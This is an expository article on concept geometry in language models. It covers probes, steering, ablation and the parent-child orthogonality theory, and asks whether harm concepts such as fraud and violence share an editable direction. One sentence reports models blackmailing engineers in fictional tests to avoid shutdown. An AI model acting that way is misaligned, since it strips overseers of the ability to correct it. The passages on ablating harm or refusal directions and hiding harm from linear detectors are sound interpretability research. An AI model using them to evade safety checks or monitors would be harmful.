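# Parent and child concept geometry in language models, applied to moral and harm concepts

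## Concepts as directions, and the question about moral concepts

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers have found that many familiar concepts, such as the gender of a noun or the sentiment of a film review, correspond to directions in the space of those vectors. Concept geometry is the study of how these directions lie relative to one another. One line of work in this field examines general concepts and their kinds. For example, animal is a parent concept, and mammal and bird are its children and each other's siblings. According to this work, the part of a child's vector that distinguishes it from its parent is at right angles to the part it inherits.

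If moral concepts followed the same pattern, a model's vectors for fraud and violence, which are both kinds of harm, would contain a common vector for harm. A developer might then change how the model handles both, and perhaps every other kind of harm, by editing that one vector.

### From text to vectors

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from the surrounding text. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", which starts from the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can end up with different ones. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers, while the larger OLMo-2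 7B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096.

After the last layer the model has to turn an activation into a prediction. It stores one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector, and scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the last activation: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the last activation on a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The probability that y comes next is then

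P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. With only two tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of about 73 percent.

As an invented example, suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands, with fraud corresponding to the vector f = (4, 3) and violence to v = (4, −3). Their dot product is 4 × 4 + 3 × (−3) = 7, and each has length √(16 + 9) = 5. The cosine between them is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, 7/(5 × 5) = 0.28. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

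The projection of a vector onto a direction measures how far the vector reaches along that direction. If the direction u has length one, the projection is the vector's dot product with u. The projection of f onto the horizontal direction u = (1, 0) is 4, which leaves a remainder of (0, 3). The vector for violence has the same projection and leaves a remainder of (0, −3). In this toy case, the two harms share a common part, (4, 0), and differ only in their remainders.

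In a space of d dimensions, as Svozil explains, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√d in size, or roughly 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions. Unrelated directions are therefore nearly orthogonal by default, and a cosine of 0.28 would be far above that level, though it would look small in two dimensions. Real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, however, so a fair comparison also needs cosines between unrelated concepts, measured in the same way.

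### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its prominence to a 2013 finding that the word vector for "king" minus the one for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step separated male from female. Under this hypothesis, an activation in a current model has coordinates along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on directions for tallness, symmetry, peak and perhaps even Matterhorn.

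The hypothesis has a strong form, that every concept a model uses is a direction, and a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute because a defender can reply that it doesn't cover whichever concept failed the test. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data. The choice of concept can matter a lot. In one of their cases, probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but told the player's own stones from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy.

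The success in finding directions for gender and sentiment is therefore only weak evidence that moral concepts have them too. A model might have a clear direction for "a request I should refuse" and only a blurred one for "harmful", even though a human would apply both labels to most of the same texts. In addition, the mathematical theory applies to the last layer, where the formula above holds, but Lee and colleagues find that the clearest directions and most effective edits reported in experiments are in the middle layers.

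### Finding a direction and editing along it

One common way of finding a direction is to train a probe, a linear classifier that takes an activation x and returns the probability that the text expresses the concept:

p(x) = σ(w · x + b).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probe separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, used probes of this form for kinds of harm, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used them for moral concerns. Each of his OLMo-2 1B probes had 2,049 adjustable numbers and was trained on 64 texts. With so few texts, many different weight vectors separate the examples perfectly, so high accuracy alone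 does not identify a single direction. He therefore retrained each probe on 200 resamplings of its data and checked how much the direction changed.

The alternative, difference in means, involves no training:

v = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it).

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computed such vectors in 14 models from short moral scenarios, using the activation at the last token of each text. A probe and a difference in means can give different directions, because a probe can give little weight to a dimension in which texts vary for unrelated reasons, while a difference in means keeps every dimension in which the averages differ.

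For both methods, what the direction can contain depends on the contrast texts. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) on texts about fraud, (4, −3) on texts about violence and (0, 0) on neutral texts. Fraud minus neutral gives (4, 3), which keeps the first coordinate that fraud and violence share, while fraud minus violence gives (0, 6), which removes it. Yu and colleagues contrasted each moral concern either with the other concerns or with breaches of social convention. Vectors made by contrasting a concern with the other concerns cannot show how much the concerns have in common.

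Once a direction is in hand, an experimenter can intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. Shah and colleagues also rescale the result to the original length of h, so that steering turns the activation without stretching it. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

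h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v.

When v has length one, this reduces to h − (h · v)v, the form that *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives. For the activation (4, 3) and the horizontal direction (1, 0), steering with α = 2 yields (6, 3) and ablation yields (0, 3). A value of zero along the direction is not always neutral. If ordinary texts have a value of 2, ablation leaves the activation 2 units below ordinary, which may have effects of its own.

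A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims about the formation of a representation from claims about its use, and only a change in the model's output after an intervention is evidence about its use.

### Moral foundations and harm categories

Researchers have mostly looked for moral structure using two existing lists of concepts. One comes from moral foundations theory, which traces people's moral judgments to several distinct kinds of intuition. The social psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham mainly developed the theory. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) used five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity. Haidt later proposed liberty, the resentment of domination,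 as a sixth. Each foundation has a matching violation, such as harm for care, cheating for fairness and betrayal for loyalty.

The theory also predicts an intermediate level that groups care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, separately from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together. The theory of dyadic morality instead reduces moral judgment to a single dimension of perceived harm. Yu and colleagues treat the separability of directions inside models as evidence about which theory is right. That is a lot to infer from a model trained on human text, but one can look for either arrangement in a model without deciding which is true of people.

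The other list comes from safety work. A harm taxonomy lists the kinds of content a model should not produce, so that developers can test or train against each kind. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had crowdworkers label 333,963 question-and-answer pairs under 14 categories, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm, misinformation and animal abuse. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, built CategoricalHarmfulQA, or CatQA, which contains 550 harmful questions in 11 categories. Each category has 5 subcategories of 10 questions. Fraud and deception, for example, is divided into identity theft, phishing, false advertising, scamming and counterfeiting. Shah and colleagues treated each of the 55 subcategories as a separate concept and trained a probe for it, using ordinary instructions as the harmless contrast.

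Both taxonomies are less tidy than a classification of animals. One answer in BeaverTails can fall under several headings, and Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between the labels for discrimination and for hate speech. CatQA files financial fraud under economic harm, though it also has a separate category for fraud. It includes subcategories for retirement planning and lobbying because its list is based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The parent concept of such a dataset is closer to "what these companies forbid" than to harm in the everyday sense. Harm is the parent of every category in a safety taxonomy, but in moral foundations theory it is the violation of one foundation among six.

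### Common parts and common edits

Write d for the direction of a particular child concept, say fraud. The structural question is whether there is a vector c, the same for every child, such that

d = c + s,

where s is specific to that child. Taken literally the answer is always yes, because any set of vectors has an average and each vector equals the average plus a remainder. The claim gains content only if c makes up a substantial share of each direction, matches a direction for the general concept estimated from other texts, and does not turn up equally among unrelated concepts.

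Cosines between siblings give a first estimate of that share. If the specific parts are orthogonal to c and to one another, and all have the same length, the cosine between any two siblings is |c|² / (|c|² + |s|²), so a cosine of 0.25 would mean that the common part accounts for a quarter of each direction's squared length. Reblitz-Richardson uses "collapse" for cosines near 1, where a single detector of moral content does not distinguish one concern from another, and "isolation" for cosines near 0. Positive values in between that show some pattern are called "integration", the only one of the three that allows both a parent and distinct children.

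The editing question is whether adding or removing a multiple of c changes how the model handles every child concept, and whether the differences among the children remain. In the toy example, steering by 2 along the horizontal direction arithmetically raises the projections onto the fraud and violence directions by 1.6 each. Whether the model then behaves differently towards fraud and violence depends on what its later layers do with those projections, so editing a common part could have no effect on behavior even if that part exists.

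An edit could also change behaviour broadly without altering any concept of harm. Reblitz-Richardson cites a 2024 finding that a single direction governs whether chat models refuse requests. An edit along this direction would change responses to questions about both fraud and violence, even if the model represented the two as unrelated concepts.

A parent-level edit is attractive mostly because it would take less work than editing each subcategory separately. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) worked category by category, and its experiments covered only some of the categories in CatQA and BeaverTails. Treating all 55 CatQA subcategories this way would require finding 55 directions, choosing a strength for each, and checking how the edits interact.

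Even then, the list would be incomplete. CatQA has a category for malware but none for animal abuse, while BeaverTails has one for animal abuse but none for malware. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Blackmail is not among CatQA's 55 subcategories. If harm concepts really do share a common part, editing that part would affect such a case even if nobody had listed it. But if the edit affected most kinds of harm and missed a few, its users would have no record of which ones to check, whereas a list at least shows which kinds its makers dealt with.

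## The theory of parent vectors, child vectors and categories as polytopes

Park and colleagues required that adding the vector for a concept such as "animal" to a model's last activation make animal words more likely without favoring mammals over birds. From this requirement and a particular way of measuring angles, they derived that a parent's vector is perpendicular to whatever distinguishes its children.

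### Why angles need a choice

In the formula for next-token probabilities, dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves only the last activation λ(x) and the two unembedding vectors:

log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

Adding a vector v to the activation therefore changes the log-odds between two tokens by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text is. Most of the theory below follows from this formula.

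Training constrains these dot products but does not determine the angles between the unembedding vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that one can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse transpose of A, without changing any probabilities, because the two operations cancel in the dot product. Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since it shifts all the scores equally. But multiplying by A can change the angles. For example, if A keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), it turns a right angle into an angle of 45 degrees.

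Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that if rewriting a model's parameters changes a measured quantity but not the model's function, that quantity is a property of the parameters as written and not of the model. General linear maps preserve lines and subspaces but not lengths or angles. So the claim that "mammal minus animal" is orthogonal to "animal" has no definite meaning until someone chooses an inner product (such as the ordinary dot product), which is a rule for multiplying two vectors that fixes lengths and angles.

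### The causal inner product and whitening

In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues used the meanings of concepts to choose the inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable, because they cannot vary freely. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the vectors of separable concepts orthogonal.

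This choice also connects two directions for the same concept. Gender, for example, has one direction among the unembedding vectors ("queen" minus "king"), which is useful for measuring the concept, and another among the activations (the activation on "She is the" minus the one on "He is the"), which is useful for changing it. Yao and colleagues stress that a probe's weights and a steering vector respond differently to a change of coordinates, even if both are lists of d numbers, and that converting one into the other takes an inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that, given enough separable concepts, a causal inner product converts each concept's measuring direction into its steering direction, so the same vector can be used to measure the concept and to change it.

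Finding this inner product directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. They took a shortcut through the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman, so they assumed that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. This narrows the choice but does not finish it: in d dimensions, d numbers remain open. They admit that they have no principle for fixing these, and in their experiments they used the simplest option,

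⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token counted equally.

The same thing can be done by changing the vectors and keeping the ordinary dot product:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average γ).

This transformation, called whitening, centers the unembedding vectors and rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. Whitening then halves the first coordinate. Ignoring the centering, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine was 0.6, become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal. Multiplying the activations by Cov(γ)^(1/2) compensates for the change, so the model's predictions stay the same. From here on, g(y) is the whitened vector of token y, ℓ is the activation after this multiplication,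 and all lengths and angles are those of these transformed vectors.

### Parents and children as sets of tokens

Park and colleagues identify an attribute w with a set of tokens, Y(w). The set for mammal includes " dog", " cats" and " Tiger". An attribute z is subordinate to w if Y(z) is a subset of Y(w), and the theory defines parenthood by this relation alone. For example, mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal token is also an animal token.

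The theory covers yes-or-no features, such as being an animal or not, and contrasts, such as mammal versus bird. A contrast is subordinate to a feature if both of its sides have the feature or both lack it. Dog versus cat is subordinate to the mammal feature, since both are mammals. Dog versus eagle is not, because only the dog is a mammal. Oak versus rock is subordinate to the animal feature, since neither is an animal, and this less obvious case is important later.

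### What a concept vector has to do

The group's earlier definition required a concept's vector to raise the probability of that concept and leave separable concepts alone. That is too weak for hierarchies. A vector could pass while raising "mammal" more than "bird", in which case it would represent a blend of animal and mammal. The strengthened definition covers subordinate concepts as well. A vector v represents a feature W if

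P(W = 1 | ℓ + αv) > P(W = 1 | ℓ) and P(Z | ℓ + αv) = P(Z | ℓ)

for every activation ℓ, every α > 0, and every Z that is separable from W or subordinate to it. For a contrast such as mammal versus bird, the second condition concerns the odds between the two sides.

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 10 percent, "eagle" 5 percent and "oak" 85 percent, and that adding the animal vector multiplies the weight of every animal token by 4. The weights become 40, 20 and 85, which rescale to probabilities of about 28, 14 and 59 percent. Both animals are now more likely, but "dog" is still exactly twice as likely as "eagle".

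An edit can preserve the odds within each English–French pair and still change the total probability of a French word. Suppose the probabilities are 10 percent for "dog", 30 for "chien", 50 for "oak" and 10 for "chêne". The same edit raises the total for French from 40 to 59 percent, because most of the animal words' probability is on "chien". Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise this problem about the group's own earlier tests, which measured differences between scores. Those differences can stay constant while the probabilities change.

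### How a direction acquires a length

A concept direction ordinarily has no natural length, because if v satisfies the definition, so does 2v. Subtracting one concept from another is therefore meaningless, since the result depends on each vector's arbitrary length. Park and colleagues found a way to determine the length.

Take two animal tokens, "dog" and "eagle". The contrast between them is subordinate to the animal feature, so adding v must leave their odds alone. By the log-odds formula,

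v · (g(dog) − g(eagle)) = 0.

The two tokens therefore have the same projection onto v, and so does every other animal token, which means that the theory does not allow for degrees of being an animal. The same argument, applied to "oak" and "rock", shows that all non-animal tokens also share one projection. Since adding v must favor animal tokens over all others, the animals' projection must be larger.

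Adding a constant vector to all the unembedding vectors changes no probability, so one can place the origin where the non-animals project to zero. Write b for the animals' projection onto a direction of length one. Park and colleagues give the animal vector, v(animal), the length b. For every token y,

v(animal) · g(y) = |v(animal)|² if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

Once the lengths of the vectors are fixed, subtracting one from another gives a meaningful result. The vector v(bird) − v(mammal) raises the scores of bird tokens, lowers those of mammal tokens and leaves all others unchanged, so it represents the contrast between mammals and birds.

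### Why the child-specific part is orthogonal

Every mammal token is an animal token, so its dot product with v(animal) is |v(animal)|². If the vector for mammal has the same dot product with v(animal) as the mammal tokens do, then

v(animal) · v(mammal) = |v(animal)|².

Subtracting |v(animal)|² from both sides gives

v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The child-specific part is at right angles to the parent.

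The derivation depends on the "if" condition, which Park and colleagues justify using the causal inner product. The difference v(mammal) − v(animal) shifts probability from other animals to mammals without changing the odds among non-animals, so it represents a contrast subordinate to animal. Adding v(animal) must not change that contrast, and they conclude that v(animal) and the difference are orthogonal. But the 2023 definition guaranteed orthogonality only for separable concepts, and animal and mammal are not separable, because nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. The theorem extends the guarantee to subordinate concepts.

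A toy case shows that this is a real assumption. In it, all mammal tokens are at (2, 2), all bird tokens are at (2, −2) and everything else is at (0, 0). The vector v(animal) = (2, 0) has a dot product of 4 with every animal token, which equals the squared length of v(animal). The vector v(mammal) = (2, 2) has a dot product of 8 with every mammal token and 0 with everything else. Then v(mammal) − v(animal) = (0, 2), which is orthogonal to v(animal), as the theorem requires.

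If the mammal tokens move to (2, 4), the animal vector is still (2, 0), but the mammal vector becomes (3, 3), the only nonzero vector whose dot product is 0 with the bird tokens and equals its own squared length with the mammal tokens. Both vectors still raise the probability of their own concept and preserve the odds they should. But the difference between them is now (1, 3), whose dot product with (2, 0) is 2, so it is no longer orthogonal to the animal vector. A linear map that sends (2, 4) to (2, 2) and keeps (2, −2) in place restores the right angle without changing any prediction. Orthogonality thus depends on both the requirement on edits and the right inner product. In the small open model Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues found no such orthogonality when they skipped the whitening.

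The theorem has four parts. In the animal case they are:

- (a) v(animal) is orthogonal to v(mammal) − v(animal). A parent is orthogonal to what distinguishes its child.
- (b) v(animal) is orthogonal to v(bird) − v(mammal). A parent is orthogonal to the contrast between two of its children.
- (c) v(animal) − v(plant) is orthogonal to v(bird) − v(mammal). A contrast between parents is orthogonal to a contrast between the children of one of them.
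- (d) v(mammal) − v(animal) is orthogonal to v(dog) − v(mammal). Each step down a chain of kinds is orthogonal to the step before it.

For the children of animal, part (b) comes from subtracting one instance of (a) from another. Part (c) also uses the fact that birds and mammals are both non-plants, so the plant vector cannot favor either. For (d), multiply out the product:

v(mammal) · v(dog) − |v(mammal)|² − v(animal) · v(dog) + v(animal) · v(mammal).

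By part (a), the first two terms cancel, and so do the last two.

Two consequences make the theory easier to check. By Pythagoras, a child's squared length is its parent's squared length plus the squared length of the child-specific part, so vectors get longer as concepts get more specific. The cosine between parent and child is the parent's length divided by the child's, or about 0.71 in the first version of the toy case.

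Read strictly, Park and colleagues' theorem does not support their reasoning that the sibling vectors v(mammal) and v(bird) should have a substantial cosine because both contain v(animal). Birds and plants are both non-mammals, so part (b), applied to the mammal feature, makes v(mammal) orthogonal to v(bird) − v(plant). The mammal vector must then have the same dot product with v(bird) as with v(plant). In the toy case, the two siblings share (2, 0), but their specific parts, (0, 2) and (0, −2), point in opposite directions, so their dot product is 4 − 4 = 0.

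Park and colleagues find that, among real nouns, siblings are more similar than unrelated concepts. This may well reflect a looser hierarchy than the theorem describes. For moral concepts, a positive cosine between fraud and violence, for example, would suggest a shared component but would not show that the exact parent–child geometry holds.

### Categories as polytopes

A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} has several values, so a single direction cannot represent it. Park and colleagues represent it by the convex hull of its members' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one. Two members give a line segment, three generally give a triangle, and four can give a tetrahedron. These shapes are called polytopes. By part (b), every edge of the animal polytope is orthogonal to v(animal), so the whole polytope lies in a flat slice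 orthogonal to that vector.

This definition accepts any list of attributes, including {dog, sandwich, running}. Park and colleagues proved that the polytope of a more natural category is a simplex, meaning that no corner is a combination of the others, if the category's members are mutually exclusive and the model can produce any probability distribution over them.

If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it could not raise the probability of fish without also changing the odds between mammal and bird. So if the model can raise the probability of fish and leave those odds unchanged, the three vectors must form a triangle. The direction of that change runs towards the fish corner, at right angles to the side between mammal and bird. The same reasoning extends to categories with more than three members.

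Mutual exclusivity is a better assumption for animal categories than for harms. No animal is both a bird and a fish, but one act can be both fraudulent and disloyal, and overlapping concepts need not form a simplex.

Stacking the levels of a hierarchy gives what mathematicians call a direct sum: each level has its own set of directions, orthogonal to those of the other levels. Plant and animal form a segment. The kinds of animal form a polytope whose edges are orthogonal to that segment, and the kinds of mammal form another, orthogonal to both. The vector for dog then splits into

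v(dog) = v(animal) + [v(mammal) − v(animal)] + [v(dog) − v(mammal)],

where the three terms are mutually orthogonal. Each term can change without disturbing the ones above it.

Park and colleagues think this could be useful for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features. Researchers might use one to look for separate features for animal, mammal and bird, but the vectors for these overlap heavily in practice and may be hard to tell apart. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal.

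### Estimating a concept vector

To apply the theory, Park and colleagues estimated v(w) from the tokens in Y(w) using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that looks for a direction along which the members of a group vary little but are well separated from everything else. They chose this over averaging the tokens' whitened vectors because the theory gives all words in the concept the same projection onto v(w), and they found that these words scatter widely when projected onto the average.

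Let m be the average of g(y) over the tokens in Y(w), and let C be their covariance matrix. The estimate is

u = C⁺m / |C⁺m|, v(w) = (u · m) u,

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse wherever C has one. Multiplying by C⁺ reduces the weight of directions in which the members differ from one another. If m = (2, 2) and the members have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 4 along the second, C⁺m is (2, 0.5). The estimate leans heavily towards the coordinate on which the members agree, and comes out at about (2.35, 0.59).

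Covariance is hard to estimate here because a concept may have as few as 50 words while Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues therefore used the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which stabilizes the covariance matrix by blending it with a multiple of the identity matrix.

Under this formula, the average dot product of v(w) with the words used to fit it is always |v(w)|², so only held-out words can test whether the concept has a vector. A parent's word list contains its children's words, and this overlap alone can produce right angles. Park and colleagues address this problem with separate controls.

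### What the theory assumes

The theorem applies only to exact representations, which almost certainly do not exist. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. If all animals must share one projection and all other tokens another, a vector with 2,048 entries has to satisfy roughly 256,000 equations, and for a generic vocabulary only the zero vector does. Park and colleagues expect projections to vary around the ideal values by much less than the gap between members and non-members. The theorem gives no limit on how far the angles can then differ from 90 degrees.

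Approximate right angles can also have other causes. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces them to how often words appear near one another. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality and polytopes appear almost everywhere.

The choice of inner product is also an assumption. Whitening uses one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, whatever text the model is reading. In their 2026 paper, Park and colleagues argue that the natural geometry of these vectors is not flat. Their steering method uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the model's current prediction, so the covariance changes from one text to the next. If they are right, a single set of angles cannot fully describe how the model turns activations into predictions.

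The theory also requires each concept to be a set of single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that this excludes cases such as Babe Ruth as a child of "baseball player", because the name takes more than one token. The restriction is more serious for harm. A list of fraud tokens might include "scam" and "forgery", but a phishing email can contain none of the words on the list. The token "shot" must be either in Y(violence) or outside it, even though the word may describe a killing or a photograph.

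The theorem does not guarantee anything about angles before the last layer, because whitening uses the unembedding vectors, which the model multiplies only with the last activation. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

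## What an edit to the parent would do to each child

Suppose that a model's harm concepts did have the geometry that Park and colleagues derive. The following vectors are an invented illustration, not a measurement of any model:

- harm = (3, 0, 0, 0)
- fraud = (3, 2, 0, 0)
- violence = (3, 0, 2, 0)
- privacy violation = (3, 0, 0, 2)

Each vector is the average activation on texts about that concept, and neutral texts average (0, 0, 0, 0). The first coordinate is the parent direction, and each child adds its own component at right angles to it. Every child has a squared length of 9 + 4 = 13. The cosine between harm and any child is 9 / (3 × √13) = 0.83, and the cosine between any two siblings is 9/13 = 0.69.

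The example is slightly less strict than the theorem. Under the theorem, adding the fraud vector would not make violence words more likely relative to neutral words. But the parent and its children are related exactly as the theorem requires, and edits to the parent depend on those relations.

### Steering and ablation

Steering by 2 along the parent direction adds (2, 0, 0, 0) to everything. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero.

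| Concept | Original | After steering by 2 | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Fraud | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Violence | (3, 0, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| Privacy violation | (3, 0, 0, 2) | (5, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

At the last layer, we can calculate how steering changes the model's predictions. Suppose the words for each harm have whitened vectors equal to those above, and neutral words are at the origin. Steering by 0.5 raises the log-odds of any harm word against a neutral word by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. The log-odds between a fraud word and a violence word change by 0.5 × (3 − 3) = 0. If the model initially gave fraud words a probability of 10 percent, violence and privacy words 5 percent each, and neutral words 80 percent, steering would change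 these to about 26, 13, 13 and 47 percent, with fraud words still twice as likely as violence words.

In a real model this holds only on average. When Park and colleagues added a plant-to-animal vector to Gemma-2B's last activation, the log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds between reptile and mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the change varied across reptile–mammal pairs with a standard deviation of 1.22, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides a pair's odds by more than 3.

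Ablation removes 9/13 of each child's squared length, or 69 percent, and leaves the child-specific part intact. The distance between any two children stays at √8, or about 2.8, and the cosine between them falls from 0.69 to 0. A probe that reads the second coordinate therefore detects fraud as well as before. A probe with weights (0, 1, 1, 1) can still detect harm, since it gives every child a score of 2 and neutral texts a score of 0. Only texts about harm in general, rather than a particular kind, become indistinguishable from neutral ones.

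### Three meanings of "reaching" a child

The geometry guarantees only that this edit moves the vector for fraud. Fraud may still be detectable, and the model may behave the same way when fraud comes up.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label. After the ablation above, fraud texts average (0, 2, 0, 0) and neutral texts average (0, 0, 0, 0), so a linear classifier can still detect fraud.

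A developer could try to satisfy it for the label "harmful". With equal numbers of texts on the three children, the harmful average is (3, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Ablating along that vector moves fraud to (0, 1⅓, −⅔, −⅔), and the three children now average to zero, the same as neutral texts. No linear classifier can separate harmful from neutral texts in that mixture. But the fraud average is still not zero, so harm would be detectable again in a sample with more fraud than violence. Hiding every child requires equal averages for fraud, violence, privacy violation and neutral texts, which means removing three directions. For the 55 subcategories of CatQA and a harmless class, it could mean removing 55. A nonlinear classifier might still succeed, because groups of texts with the same average can be spread out differently.

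An edit's effect on behavior has to be tested separately. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts an erasure as successful if it degrades the behavior associated with the concept and leaves other behavior alone. After "dog" is erased, for instance, the model should caption pictures of dogs inaccurately and do everything else as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one such test, amnesic probing, which ablates a probe direction and measures how the model's outputs change.

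Removing almost anything can do some damage, so the test also needs a control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions with one older method hurt the model's main task more than removing the concept did in two cases out of three. In those cases, the damage from removing the concept is not evidence that the model was using it. LEACE and a simpler method based on class averages passed the same control.

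### What the later layers read

Whether ablating the parent changes behavior depends on which coordinates the later layers use. Suppose they compute a refusal score, the dot product of the activation with some readout vector, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 1.5. Four possible readouts give four different results for the same ablation:

| Readout | Fraud score, before → after | Violence score, before → after | Effect on refusals |
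|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | Stop for every child |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | None |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 | None, though scores fall by more than half |
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | 7 → 4 | 3 → 0 | Stop for violence, continue for fraud |

With the readout (1, 1, 1, 1), the parent direction looks more important under steering than under ablation. Steering a neutral text by 2 along this direction raises its score from 0 to 2 and triggers a refusal, so the parent direction is enough to produce the behavior. Ablating it from a harmful text does not prevent the refusal, because the child-specific part is also enough.

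*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports two directions related to moral judgment in Qwen2.5-7B. One tracked whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences, and the other tracked whether the right verdict was permissive. Adding either direction shifted the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable", by more than a standard deviation in several conditions, but ablating them at the same layer had almost no selective effect. Shi attributes this to the model encoding the information redundantly. A direction may therefore still play a part in behavior when ablating it does nothing, and successful steering is only weak evidence that removing the direction would suppress the behavior.

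A direction can also detect a concept very well but control it poorly. In the worked example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1) both separate every child from neutral texts perfectly, yet they are orthogonal, and a given readout may respond to only one of them. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found something similar when they asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places such as "Norlandia". Two directions separated invented from real entities almost perfectly, although the cosine between them was only 0.11. Neither was close to the direction that made the model decline to answer, with cosines of 0.12 and −0.06. Adding the difference-in-means direction made the model fabricate more. But for the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a code block, a single direction both detected and controlled the format.

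Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined the directions between a probe and a difference in means. Let Δμ be the difference in means and Σ the covariance of activations within each class. They computed

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the classes, as a probe would, and a very large λ gives back the difference in means. They compared steering effects at a fixed amount of disturbance to neutral text, so that no direction could win simply by pushing harder. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best detecting directions were. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment the penalty mostly vanished,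 so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

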